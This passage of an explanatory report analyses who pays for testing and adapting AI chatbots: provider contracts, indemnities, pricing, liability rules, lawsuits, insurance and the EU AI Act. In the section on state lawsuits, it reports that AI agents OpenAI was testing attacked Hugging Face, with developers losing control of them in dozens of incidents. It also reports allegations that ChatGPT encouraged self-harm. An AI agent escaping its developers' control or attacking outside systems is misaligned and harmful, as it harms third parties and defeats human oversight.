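| A traveller misses a deadline because of a wrong answer and wins compensation from the agency | Agency |
| A traveller misses a deadline and never complains | Traveller |

This division makes some economic sense. Whether a model reproduces copyrighted text depends largely on how the provider trained it, and the risk is similar for many customers. The accuracy of a refund answer depends heavily on the agency's documents and tests. If the provider covered every wrong refund, the agency would have less reason to keep its hotel terms up to date. But some wrong answers come from faults in the general model that only the provider can fix, and under the contracts the deployer bears those losses too.

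Grounding and adaptation can also weaken the protection against copyright claims. Anthropic's indemnity doesn't apply to the extent that a claim arises from the customer's inputs, or from changing the output or combining it with technology or content from elsewhere. OpenAI has a similar exclusion and another for fine-tuning files that the customer had no right to use. An agency that feeds a guidebook into its chatbot may therefore lose cover for a claim about the guidebook. Buying grounding from the provider may be safer, since Google Cloud (2026) covers its own search-based grounding.

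OpenAI also withdraws its indemnity if the customer disabled, ignored or failed to use a relevant citation, filtering or safety feature, so a contract can reward a deployer for taking precautions. In principle, a contract could do something similar for accuracy, for example by having the provider refund part of the fees if a model falls below an agreed score on the agency's own tests. Better contracts between provider and deployer require a measure of performance, and the test set would provide one. The two sides would have to agree on the questions, and the agency would have to keep some of them secret so that the provider couldn't train the model to pass.

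Customers also indemnify providers. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, a customer had to cover third-party claims related to its own applications, and the liability cap didn't limit that duty. If a traveller had sued OpenAI over the agency's chatbot, the agency might have had to pay the full amount, although it could recover only a year's fees from OpenAI for most of its own losses. Anthropic asks for less, requiring customers to cover claims related to their inputs or to uses that break its rules. In a US government version of Google's terms published by the reseller Carahsoft, the customer likewise covers claims arising from its own materials or from breaches of Google's usage rules.

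### Human review in high-risk uses

Providers also require deployers to take precautions in areas where a mistake could seriously harm someone. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* lists eleven such areas, including medical advice, credit, housing, employment and insurance. A qualified person with authority to change the model's recommendation must review it before the deployer acts on it or gives it as advice. The deployer must also tell the affected person that it used AI. Anthropic's 2025 *Usage Policy Update* limited the high-risk requirements to outputs that consumers see. The current policy also covers decisions the public doesn't see, such as ranking job applicants.

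OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, ban automating high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review. OpenAI also requires a licensed professional to be suitably involved when a tool gives people tailored advice that needs a licence. Google requires human supervision of consequential automated decisions in areas such as employment and healthcare, according to ConductAtlas' *Google Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*. In October 2026, Google extended its ban on certain high-risk activities to cover AI agents, according to ConductAtlas' *Google Cloud Terms*.

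Open-weight models can come with far fewer conditions and no protection. Alibaba released Qwen3-32B, the model Verint chose, under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that gives users wide freedom to modify and sell what they build.

| Supplier | Indemnity for business customers | Main duties in high-risk uses |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Intellectual-property claims | Human review of high-stakes actions, and a licensed professional for tailored licensed advice |
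| Anthropic | Intellectual-property claims from paid use | Review by a qualified person, and disclosure to the person affected |
| Google Cloud | Intellectual-property claims from paid use of listed services | Human supervision of consequential automated decisions |
| Alibaba, for Qwen3-32B under Apache 2.0 | None | None in the licence |

The deployer pays for both the model and human review, and the review can cost far more. If a qualified reviewer earns $60 an hour and spends three minutes on each case, each review costs $3, compared with 2 cents for the tokens in the travel agency's example.

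Anthropic reduces this cost by exempting some decisions from review when they are entirely in the person's favour and the law allows it. An insurer that receives 1,000 claims a month and pays 800 in full can skip review for those 800, which cuts its monthly review cost from $3,000 to $600. This focuses reviewers' time on the claimants who have most to lose from a mistake. It also makes claims paid in full slightly cheaper to process than those refused or partly paid, which still need a reviewer.

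Mandatory review can reduce the return on testing. The agent team in the earlier example recovered the cost of its test set by halving its checking. A deployer that must review every recommendation can't save money that way, though better outputs may still take less time to review. The rule offers the most protection where a deployer would otherwise have done little testing, and less where reviewers see so many good answers that they stop reading carefully.

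Providers also have trouble checking whether the review took place. Anthropic monitors use of its models, can ask customers for information and can suspend their access. But it can't easily tell from a request and the model's answer whether a loan officer read the answer before refusing the loan. The policies require some work from deployers, but providers can't fully check it, so moving liability between the two could still change how careful deployers are.

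The same policies can make thorough testing harder. OpenAI bans "unsolicited safety testing", and Anthropic requires prior authorisation for deliberate attempts to get round a model's safeguards. Testers in Singapore's pilot imitated hostile customers, and a deployer planning similar tests may need its provider's permission. Neither company probably wants to stop a travel agency from trying to trick its own chatbot into promising a refund, and OpenAI explicitly permits model evaluation and benchmarking. Still, a cautious agency might ask first, which adds to the cost of work the contract already assigns to it.

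### How charges influence adaptation

Providers charge mainly for tokens, but most of the cost of evaluation is people's time. A test with 300 cases of the same length as the agency's chats would use about $6 of tokens. At $100 an hour, a typical evaluation in the Singapore pilot would cost $5,000 to $10,000 in labour. Free credits would therefore do little to encourage testing, and help with writing the test cases and grading the answers would do much more.

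Token prices have a larger effect on the choice between prompts and fine-tuning. A deployer pays for the worked examples in a prompt each time the model reads them, but it pays for fine-tuning once and may then be able to leave the examples out. Suppose the examples add 3,000 tokens, or 0.9 cents, to each request, and fine-tuning to replace them costs $5,000. The deployer recovers that cost after about 556,000 requests. The travel agency would take 15 years to reach that number, but a company with Verint's 5.3 million chats a month would take about three days. Discounts for repeated text would lengthen both periods. Charging by the token therefore encourages small deployers to write longer prompts and large ones to fine-tune, where they still can.

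How a provider charges for fine-tuning also determines who buys it. Suppose fine-tuning costs the provider $1,000 per customer and saves the deployer 2 cents of staff time on each chat for a year. It is then worth $720 to an agency with 36,000 chats a year and $7,200 to one with ten times as many. If the provider charges $1,000 upfront, only the larger agency buys, which is efficient because the smaller one would gain less than the work costs. If the provider adds 1 cent to the price of every chat instead, both agencies buy, with the smaller one paying $360 and the larger one $3,600. Charging by usage therefore helps small deployers adapt models, including some for whom the work is worth less than it costs.

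A provider can also do some of the adaptation through its default settings. Many models now write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and more reasoning can improve accuracy but costs more and takes longer. *Keep, Customize, or Exit* (Gundogan, Turkmen and Bastopcu, 2026) studies a game in which the provider sets a price per token and a default amount of reasoning, and the user then accepts the default, chooses another amount or leaves. In this game, the default changes the amount of reasoning only if users value the convenience of not choosing. Otherwise, any user who stays gets the amount that is best for them at that price.

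For a small deployer, that convenience can be worth more than the tokens. Suppose the default uses 500 more tokens per chat than the agency needs. At $15 per million tokens, the agency wastes $22.50 a month. If finding a better setting takes a day of staff time costing $800, the agency would need about three years to recover that cost, so it makes sense to keep the default. A large deployer would save enough to justify finding the better setting. Gundogan and colleagues tested their assumptions about reasoning and accuracy by giving mathematics and science questions to two small open-weight models, so their experiments don't show how often real deployers change the settings.

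Prices can also change after a deployer has adapted a model. Anthropic can raise its published prices or end the contract with 30 days' notice. OpenAI's 2025 agreement allowed it to change prices after fourteen days. Hashimoto and Yu argued that two parties who both invest would want to fix future prices beforehand, but these standard terms give a deployer only a few weeks of certainty. A larger customer may be able to negotiate a longer commitment.

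Restrictions on training can make it more expensive to leave a provider. OpenAI now bars customers from using its models' outputs, including grades and labels, to train a model meant to replace its own, unless their agreement allows it. Anthropic requires permission to train any AI model on its outputs. In the earlier example, the agency could switch providers for $30,000 because it had kept its tests and training examples. Suppose the old model wrote $40,000 worth of those examples, so the agency can't use them to train a replacement. Switching then costs $70,000, and the provider can raise the monthly bill by up to about $3,600 before the agency leaves, compared with $1,550 in the earlier example. Examples written by the agency's own staff cost more at first but make it easier to switch.

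### Work that providers pay for

Providers sometimes do part of the deployment-specific work themselves by placing their own engineers with a customer to connect a model to the customer's systems and adapt it to the task. Google Cloud has terms that allow its engineers to build a free proof of concept, a trial version of a system, using the customer's data. OpenAI's *Professional services security measures* (2026) sets security rules for subcontractors that provide professional services to the company or on its behalf. Both documents show that providers offer such help, but neither includes spending figures that would show how much of the total cost they bear.

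A simple calculation suggests that free engineering will go mostly to large customers. Suppose a proof of concept costs the provider $50,000, half of what a customer pays is profit, and customers stay for an average of 24 months. With the same discount rate as before, a bank that spends $20,000 a month is worth about $194,000 to the provider. If the free work raises the chance of winning the bank's business from 50 to 80 per cent, it adds about $58,000 to the provider's expected profit before the cost of the work. That is more than the $50,000 cost, so the provider makes the offer. The travel agency spends about $59 a month and is worth less than $600 to the provider. Even if the free work raised the chance of winning the agency's business from zero to 100 per cent, the offer would make sense only if the agency spent more than about $5,200 a month.

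Whether this resembles Becker's shared investment depends on when the work takes place. Becker expected each side's share of the cost to match its share of the return. A provider fits that description when it helps an existing customer adapt a model because it will profit from the customer's continued use. A free trial before the customer has committed is more like a hiring cost, since both sides are finding out whether the model suits the job. It also resembles the free courses at the temporary-help agencies Autor studied.

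Free work may also leave the customer more dependent on the provider. If the provider's engineers build the agency's search index and tests inside the provider's own platform, the agency saves money now but may have to rebuild them when it leaves. A deployer that accepts such help should therefore ask for copies of the documents, test questions and grades in a format other suppliers can use.

Providers may use data from customers who don't pay. Under Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024), Google could use prompts and answers from its free service to improve its products, and human reviewers might read them. It didn't use paying customers' prompts and answers in this way. The difference still applies, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini API Terms of Service*. The 2024 terms gave users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom the same protection as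 paying customers, even on the free service. An agency that uses the free service to save perhaps $59 a month might help to improve a model that its rivals use.

Contracts usually limit providers' use of paying customers' data for training. Anthropic is not allowed to train models on its commercial customers' content, and OpenAI's 2025 agreement allowed it only with the customer's explicit consent. This protects the agency's investment in its own examples, but the provider doesn't automatically learn from mistakes common to many of its customers. A customer can report these mistakes, though OpenAI's 2025 agreement let the company use such feedback "without restriction or compensation".

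A small reward could persuade an agency to run a test it would otherwise skip. In the earlier example, a test costing 10 would reveal a fault that costs each of 16 agencies 2, so no agency runs it alone. If the provider can collect half of the 32 that the agencies would save, it could pay 10 for the report and keep 6. The testing agency would receive that 10 and keep 1 of its own saving, for a total of 11, which is more than the test cost. Companies already pay outsiders for reports of security holes. Deployers' reports of ordinary errors are harder to reward, because the provider has to distinguish faults in its model from problems in one customer's documents.

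### Specialist vendors and shared tests

A specialist vendor can spread the cost of testing over far more users than a small deployer has. If the travel agency pays $10,000 for an evaluation and handles 36,000 chats a year, testing adds 28 cents to each chat. At Verint's volume, even a $1 million evaluation would add less than 2 cents. When a provider retires a model, a vendor can also test the replacement once for all its clients, as Verint did.

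Each deployer still has to do some of the work. A vendor can check that its chatbot understands consumer law and reads fare rules correctly, but those tests don't show whether a particular travel agency has uploaded this morning's hotel terms or given its managers the right to approve refunds. Likewise, a records supplier's tests elsewhere can't show how a predictive model performs on one hospital's patients.

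A deployer that buys from a vendor also adds another contract to the chain. Under Anthropic's terms the vendor is the customer, so the vendor has to evaluate the outputs and warn its users to check them. If the vendor sells its product on similar terms, the travel agency still has no guarantee of accuracy. A vendor can offer one more easily than a general provider, because it knows what its product is for and can measure how often it fails. Advertising is a poor substitute for that guarantee, given how often LexisNexis's product hallucinated when Magesh and colleagues tested it.

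Vendors' tests of their own products also need an outside check, as OpenEvidence's smaller lead on an independent benchmark suggests. A vendor would prefer to publish the test it does best on, so buyers need at least some questions that the vendor hasn't chosen or seen.

Deployers could instead pay for a shared test suite. Suppose the 16 travel agencies would each spend $10,000 to test alone. A suite covering consumer law and common fare rules costs $60,000 to build, after which each agency needs only $4,000 of local testing. Together they would spend $124,000, or $7,750 each, instead of $160,000. The suite saves money only if more than ten agencies share the cost.

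But if anybody can use the finished suite, an agency that contributes nothing spends only $4,000. If seven agencies held back in the hope of using it for free, the other nine would each have to spend $10,667 in total. Testing alone would cost them less, so they would not build the suite. An association could prevent this by limiting the suite to paying members, or a testing company could build it and sell access for $5,000. With all 16 agencies as customers, the company would collect $80,000 and each agency would still save $1,000 compared with testing alone.

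If the suite stays private, a seventeenth agency that can't afford the fee may go without the tests, even though letting it use them would cost almost nothing. A provider could pay for the suite and give it away to attract customers from the whole sector. But it would then have a reason to choose questions that its own model answers well, so the agencies might prefer that their association write the questions and the provider contribute only money.

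## Liability for harm and who then pays for prevention

The travel agency's contract with its provider doesn't bind a customer who misses a refund deadline because of a wrong answer. If she sues, liability law determines which company has to compensate her, and a company that expects to pay for mistakes has a reason to prevent them.

### Accidents that two companies can prevent

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, sets out the standard analysis in *Foundations of Economic Analysis of Law* (2004). A precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents. Suppose a chatbot has a 30 per cent chance of making a mistake that costs a customer 100. The provider can spend 5 on further training to cut that chance by 10 percentage points, and the deployer can spend 5 on tests and repairs to cut it by another 10 points. Each precaution prevents 10 of expected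 harm, so both companies should act. The combined cost of precautions and expected harm then falls from 30 to 20.

If only the deployer is liable, it spends 5 to save 10 in expected compensation. The provider saves nothing by acting, so it does nothing unless a contract gives it a reason, and the total cost is 25. If only the provider is liable, the result is the same with the roles reversed.

Splitting compensation between the companies doesn't solve the problem. If each pays half, a precaution that prevents 10 of harm saves the company taking it 5, which is what the precaution costs. If each precaution cost 6, neither company would act, although each precaution would still prevent 10 of harm. Holmstrom found the same problem in teams.

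A rule based on fault can work better. Suppose the provider has to pay the full 100 if it skipped its precaution, and the deployer has to pay otherwise. The provider takes its precaution, because spending 5 avoids an expected payment of at least 20. The deployer then knows it will pay for any remaining harm, so it takes its precaution too. The total cost is 20, even though only one company ever compensates the customer.

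Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists the conditions behind efficiency results of this kind: companies must be rational, fully informed and uninsured, and courts must work as the law intends. Most of these conditions are doubtful in chatbot cases. For example, a court would need to know which tests a careful travel agency runs on its chatbot, and even OpenAI says that definitive practices have not yet emerged.

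### A deployer that cannot pay

Now suppose the deployer owns only 40, so it can lose no more than that. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof. Cutting the chance of a mistake by 10 percentage points would save it only 4 on average, less than the 5 the precaution costs, so it does nothing. It would need assets of more than 50 for the precaution to be worth buying.

The table compares four rules. In each cell, the number is the total cost of precautions and expected harm.

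| Who pays the customer | Deployer can pay in full | Deployer can lose at most 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Always the deployer | Deployer acts, 25 | Neither acts, 30 |
| Always the provider | Provider acts, 25 | Provider acts, 25 |
| Provider if it was careless, otherwise the deployer | Both act, 20 | Provider acts, 25 |
| Deployer if it was careless, otherwise the provider | Both act, 20 | Both act, 20 |

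The last rule works for the poorer deployer because being careful removes its liability. If it skips the test, it has a 20 per cent chance of losing 40, an expected loss of 8. The test costs 5 and reduces that loss to zero. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows more generally that a fault rule can motivate defendants to take care when they are too poor for strict liability to affect them. In this example, though, a deployer with less than 25 to lose would still skip the test.

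A provider that has to cover whatever the deployer can't pay also has a reason to help pay for testing. After a mistake, the deployer would pay 40 and the provider 60, so the deployer's test would save the deployer 4 and the provider 6. If the provider paid 2 of the test's cost, both would gain. The provider would have to check, though, that the deployer ran the test.

Character.AI, a chatbot company that investors once valued at more than $1 billion, is an example of a defendant with limited assets. Families had sued it over the deaths of underage users. It announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026 (Futurism, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). In early December a buyer bid more than $32 million for its platform, according to the company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, though a court still had to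 approve the sale.

The bankruptcy doesn't prove that the lawsuits brought the company down, and the families may have other sources of compensation, such as insurance. But the sale price gives a sense of scale. Suppose a company worth $32 million could spend $5 million to remove a 10 per cent chance of causing $200 million of harm. The precaution would prevent $20 million of expected harm but save the owners only $3.2 million in expected losses, so they would have no financial reason to take it.

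Character.AI also built models of its own, so it was both provider and deployer, and its case doesn't show what happens when a poor deployer uses a rich company's model. Google's position in the same litigation is closer to that situation. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) reports that Google remained a defendant in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a 14-year-old's suicide. Google didn't run the chatbot, but the plaintiff alleged that it had contributed the underlying technology while knowing the risks.

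### Where the liability should fall

The deployer is the natural company to hold liable when a mistake depends on the particular use. The travel agency chose to let a chatbot answer questions about refunds, and only the agency can replace last year's hotel terms. It also decides how many customers to send to the chatbot. Shavell distinguishes how carefully someone does something from how much of it they do. A motorist, for example, can drive more carefully or drive fewer miles. If the agency must pay for all the harm its chatbot causes, it has reason to consider both how carefully it runs the chatbot and how much it uses it.

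A deployer may be unable to repair a fault in the model, or even to know about it. If a model tends to promise refunds whenever a customer mentions a death, the deployer can add a filter, but it can't retrain a closed model. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) says it didn't know that the supplier of its chatbot, Tessa, had added generative AI to it. Making NEDA pay for the resulting harm would have given it a reason to ask about such changes, but would have given the supplier little reason to disclose them unprompted.

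A provider can repair a general fault once for everyone, which avoids the duplicated spending in Tsoy's model. Liability gives the provider a reason to make the repair even when customers wouldn't pay extra for it.

The drawback is that the provider can't see the hotel's new terms, and an agency that never pays for mistakes has less reason to keep them current. If the provider were liable for every use and couldn't tell careful deployers from careless ones, it might also turn away high-risk customers such as hospitals, including those that would have used the model well.

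Hilbert argues that each company should be responsible for its own decisions. The developer would be liable for the model's general tendencies and known faults, and the deployer for its choice of task, audience, safeguards and warnings. A deployer that removed the provider's safeguards would bear a larger share of the liability. When nobody can separate the companies' contributions to the harm, Hilbert would apply joint and several liability, which lets the victim collect the full amount from either company.

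Proof is the main difficulty, as Hilbert acknowledges. Suppose a health chatbot gives dangerous advice in answer to an ordinary question. The model's tendency to invent facts contributed, and so did the deployer's decision to use it for health advice, but nobody can trace the answer to one setting. Hilbert proposes presuming that a system was defective when it causes a foreseeable kind of harm, unless the company proves that it took adequate care. That would help a badly injured patient, but a traveller who has lost $800 still couldn't afford experts to argue over which company was at fault.

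The case for holding both companies liable is the strongest of the three, provided that each company's share of the damages depends on what it failed to do. Splitting damages by fixed percentages would weaken both companies' incentives to prevent harm. Contracts can also undo part of any split, since a liable provider can raise its fees or require its customers to reimburse it.

### What courts have decided about deployers

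The best-known ruling on a deployer's liability for its chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-price ticket to his grandmother's funeral and apply for the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline then refused the discount because he hadn't applied before the flight. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected that argument, finding that it made no difference "whether the information comes from a static page or a chatbot", and ordered the airline to pay $812.02 in damages and fees.

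Other courts don't have to follow this tribunal's decision. The case concerned only the airline, so it didn't settle what a software supplier might owe. But the decision suggests that a travel agency can't escape a claim by blaming its chatbot or by pointing to a correct policy elsewhere on its website.

Small awards like this one give deployers a weak incentive to prevent errors if few customers claim. Suppose a $10,000 evaluation would prevent 30 errors that each cost a customer $800. It would prevent $24,000 of harm, so it is worth running. But if only one customer in ten asks for compensation, the deployer would save just $2,400 and so skips the evaluation, even though the law entitles all 30 customers to compensation.

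California has put part of the reasoning in *Moffatt* into a statute. AB 316, which took effect on January 1, 2026, applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that a plaintiff blames for harm. Under section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, such a defendant can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had used this defence successfully, so the law mainly prevents defendants from using it in future.

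AB 316 doesn't specify how a provider and a deployer should divide the cost. The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet feared that an earlier version would stop companies from presenting evidence about what the AI did. The enacted text lets defendants dispute causation and foreseeability and present evidence of someone else's fault. The travel agency can therefore still blame its provider, and the provider can blame the agency's documents. The plaintiff has to prove the same things as before.

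A vendor between the two may also be liable. *Mobley v. Workday* concerns software that screens job applicants for employers. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2024 ruling let the case proceed on the claim that the vendor had acted as the employers' agent. The ruling did not hold the vendor liable, although Hilbert describes the case as one in which a court held a company liable. If such claims succeed, vendors will have more reason to test their products for discrimination, and employers will have another company to share the cost with.

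### The state lawsuits against OpenAI

The largest public cases concern OpenAI's own conduct more than its customers' products. Florida sued first, in June 2026. Its ten-count consumer-protection suit also seeks to hold the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable (Tech Times, *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman as States Open New Front*, 2026). Without personal liability, a manager might lose little if the company couldn't pay. In September a federal judge sent the case back to state court.

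On October 14, eight more states filed separate suits: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the states allege that OpenAI misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety, and that the chatbot reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and sometimes encouraged users to harm themselves or others. They want penalties, damages and court-ordered changes to the product. OpenAI says it has introduced age-specific protections, including parental controls, and will keep strengthening its safeguards.

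These suits rely on state consumer-protection laws, which punish misleading claims about safety. A company can reduce its legal risk under these laws by testing more or by promising less, so the effect on actual safety is uncertain. Because OpenAI both provides and deploys ChatGPT, the cases are also unlikely to show how a court would divide the blame between OpenAI and a hospital or travel agency that had built its own chatbot on an OpenAI model.

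California's suit, filed on November 16, is even further from deployment. It concerns a July cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by agents that OpenAI was testing. The state argues in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General, 2026) that the public "should not be forced to bear the cost of protecting themselves" from OpenAI's experiments. The claim is about third-party harm, since Hugging Face had no part in the tests.

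The size of any penalty will depend on how the court counts violations. California seeks $2,500 from each defendant per violation, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The complaint refers to more than 80 incidents in which OpenAI lost control of agents during testing. If the court counted 80 violations, one per incident, the two OpenAI defendants would pay $400,000 together, which would hardly affect the company's spending on safety. Counting every misled consumer could produce a much larger total. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and change its practices, which could matter more than the penalties.

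Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss three private lawsuits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that product liability does not apply because ChatGPT is not a product. The judge in *Garcia*, however, treated Character.AI's chatbot as a product at an early stage of that case. Whether a chatbot counts as a product matters for prevention because product liability can cover faults in a model's design even when the company never promised that the model was safe.

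### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a 1985 law and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. EU member states must put it into national law by December 9, 2026. A person who suffers harm won't have to prove that the manufacturer was negligent, only that the product was defective and caused the damage. A court can presume a defect if the company refuses to disclose relevant evidence.

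"Manufacturer" can cover both the model provider and a company that sells a system built on the model. The European Parliament's summary says that the maker of a defective component is liable alongside the maker of the finished product. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a business selling an AI agent under its own brand is liable without fault, whoever supplied the model. A patient injured by a medical chatbot could therefore have a claim against the company that sold it and, if the model itself was defective, against the model's provider. Liability limits in the contracts between those companies don't reduce what they owe the patient.

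The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial losses. The travel agency's customer who lost her refund would have no claim under it and would have to rely on contract law or another national rule. ActuIA makes the same point about JPMorgan, which leaves its customers to bear the losses caused by its AI agent. The new rules are therefore likely to do more to encourage testing of medical chatbots than of chatbots that handle refunds or investments.

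Liability rules may also discourage some useful adaptation. Companies that materially alter a product before reselling it can become liable for it, according to Product Law Perspective (2026), a law-firm blog. If courts treat fine-tuning as a material alteration, a vendor that fine-tunes a model to make it safer for hospitals could take on liability that it would have avoided by reselling the original. Courts have not yet decided how much adaptation counts as material.

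Providers may remain responsible after a sale. Januschewsky (2026) writes in *Neue Produkthaftung* that a faulty update or a missing security update can lead to liability for as long as the manufacturer controls the software. A provider that automatically moves customers to a new model has such control. If the new model gave dangerous advice that the old one didn't, a claimant could argue that the provider had introduced the defect.

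The rules won't start everywhere on time. Januschewsky reports that on December 4, five days before the deadline, the Austrian government had still not put its bill before parliament. Until a country passes its new law, a claimant there usually can't rely on an EU directive directly against a private company, so the old rules will continue to apply for a while.

The EU has no separate AI liability law. The European Commission proposed one in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU rules. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new proposal, while the centre-right argued that Europe needed less regulation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

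### When insurers would require testing

Insurance can pay victims when a deployer can't, but it can also make the deployer less careful, which economists call moral hazard. If a policy covers the full 100 and costs the same for every customer, a deployer saves nothing by testing its chatbot. Trout asks when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh moral hazard. Insurers can charge careful customers less, inspect customers' practices, refuse to cover those who don't take certain precautions, or leave customers to pay part of each loss.

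In the earlier example, the deployer has 40 to lose. Once the provider has acted, an insurer that covers the full harm expects to pay 20 if the deployer doesn't test and 10 if it does. If premiums match these expected payouts, the deployer spends 5 on the test and saves 10 on its premium. The arrangement is worthwhile as long as checking that the test took place costs less than 5.

Making the deployer pay the first part of each loss wouldn't be enough here. The deployer can't pay more than 40, so its precaution would still save it at most 4. The insurer has to examine the testing directly.

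But this deployer wouldn't buy the policy on financial grounds alone, because it would pay 15 (10 for the premium and 5 for the test) to avoid an expected loss of 8. The companies least able to pay for the harm they cause therefore have little reason to insure against it, unless the law or a contract requires them to.

An insurer also has no reason to demand a test that costs more than it saves in claims. If a $10,000 evaluation would halve a deployer's yearly claims, it would save the insurer only $1,000 on the travel agency, where it expects to pay $2,000, but $200,000 on a hospital where it expects to pay $400,000. Insurers are therefore likely to require serious testing from large or high-risk deployers, and perhaps only a questionnaire from small ones.

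Trout expects insurers to improve safety less for small risks and for accidents involving a company's own customers, because customers and competitors already put some pressure on the company. He expects insurance to help more with catastrophes that harm outsiders. For these, he recommends requiring the few leading AI developers to insure, ideally through a company they own together. He prefers this to a broad requirement for shallow coverage, so his proposal would do little to prevent ordinary errors by a hospital's or travel agency's chatbot. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in AI insurance, although he says the company didn't fund the research.

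Trout also finds that insurance works best when one party is liable without any inquiry into fault. This seems to conflict with the earlier example, in which a fault rule did better than strict liability. But the fault rule relies on a court to recognize careful testing after an accident, while Trout relies on an insurer to demand it beforehand. Insurers don't always do this well. Trout cites critics who describe insurers that charged too little to win customers, or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information.

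Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability for businesses that deploy AI agents could discourage their use if the businesses could not practically manage or insure the risk. They use this to argue for a legal registry of AI agents they designed, but the point about insurance doesn't depend on the registry. A deployer that can neither cover a large loss nor insure against it may abandon a useful system or put it in a subsidiary with few assets.

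Public schemes could compensate victims where private insurance falls short. Hilbert suggests using the American vaccine fund as a model. That fund collects a tax on every dose, and about 60 per cent of its awards come through settlements with no finding that the vaccine caused the injury. A similar charge on AI use would help people whose claims are hard to prove. But if every deployer paid the same rate, testing would not lower anyone's charge, so the fund would need to charge less to deployers with good records.

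Insurers have begun to exclude AI risks and to sell cover for them. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. If a deployer's insurer adopts one, the deployer bears those losses itself. A deployer with assets to lose then has more reason to test its system, but if it has no such assets, the people it harms may go without compensation.

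The Financial Times reported in May 2025 that insurers at Lloyd's of London had started to offer cover for chatbot errors through a company called Armilla. Armilla assesses a model first, and the policy pays if the model later performs worse than expected. A deployer can't buy this cover without a test, because the insurer needs a starting level of accuracy to compare with. The cover would suit a travel agency that fears its provider's next update will make its chatbot less accurate, but it wouldn't pay for mistakes that the chatbot makes at the expected rate.

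## Legal duties to test and to share information

A customer can sue the travel agency only after its chatbot has caused her a loss. Regulators can act earlier, by requiring companies to test a system before anyone relies on it or to pass on what they know about a model's faults. The EU and some American states and cities have adopted such rules. But as of December 2026, most of the EU's testing duties do not yet apply, and Colorado has dropped the assessments it had planned to require.

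### Who must do what under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, which became law in 2024, applies to companies that sell in the EU, wherever they are based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Its term "provider" covers both the company that trains a general-purpose model and any company that puts out a finished AI system under its own name, whoever trained the model inside it. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) calls the second kind of company a system provider. A travel agency that builds a chatbot on a rented model and launches it on its own website is both the system provider and the deployer.

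Under Article 53, a model provider must give businesses that build on its model enough documentation to understand what the model can and can't do. It must include the tasks the model is meant for, its acceptable-use policy, the inputs it accepts and the kinds of data used to train it, but it needn't include test results. Providers of the most capable models must also test for large-scale dangers. The EU's voluntary code of practice lists four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The test documentation is for the European Commission's AI Office, not the travel agency, and none of these tests would reveal that a chatbot misquotes a hotel's deadline.

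The main duties to test a finished product apply only to high-risk systems. These include safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices, and systems used in eight listed areas, such as education and the administration of justice. Software that screens job applications counts as high-risk, while a chatbot that handles refunds almost certainly doesn't. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), the Commission has confirmed that putting a human in the loop does not change the classification.

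The provider of a high-risk system must test it before sale, against measures and thresholds it has set in advance for the system's purpose. It must also state the system's accuracy in the instructions and monitor the system after sale. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that a system can be accurate only if there is a right answer. An AI agent that allocates scarce housing assistance has to weigh efficiency, fairness and local priorities, so there may be no right answer to test it against.

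An employer that buys such a system to sift applications has lighter duties. It must follow the instructions, assign a competent person to oversee the system, watch how it performs and report serious problems to the provider. It doesn't have to test the system on its own applicants before launch. Public bodies and some private deployers, such as banks that score borrowers' credit, must also assess the effect on people's fundamental rights, but they can do that without running any tests.

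| Who | Main duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Providers and deployers | Help staff to understand AI | February 2, 2025 |
| Model provider | Give documentation to businesses that build on the model | August 2, 2025 for new models |
| Provider of a system that talks to people | Make sure they know it is AI | August 2, 2026 |
| Provider of a high-risk system | Test before sale, state accuracy, monitor afterwards | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for regulated products |
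| Deployer of a high-risk system | Follow instructions, oversee, monitor and report | Same dates |

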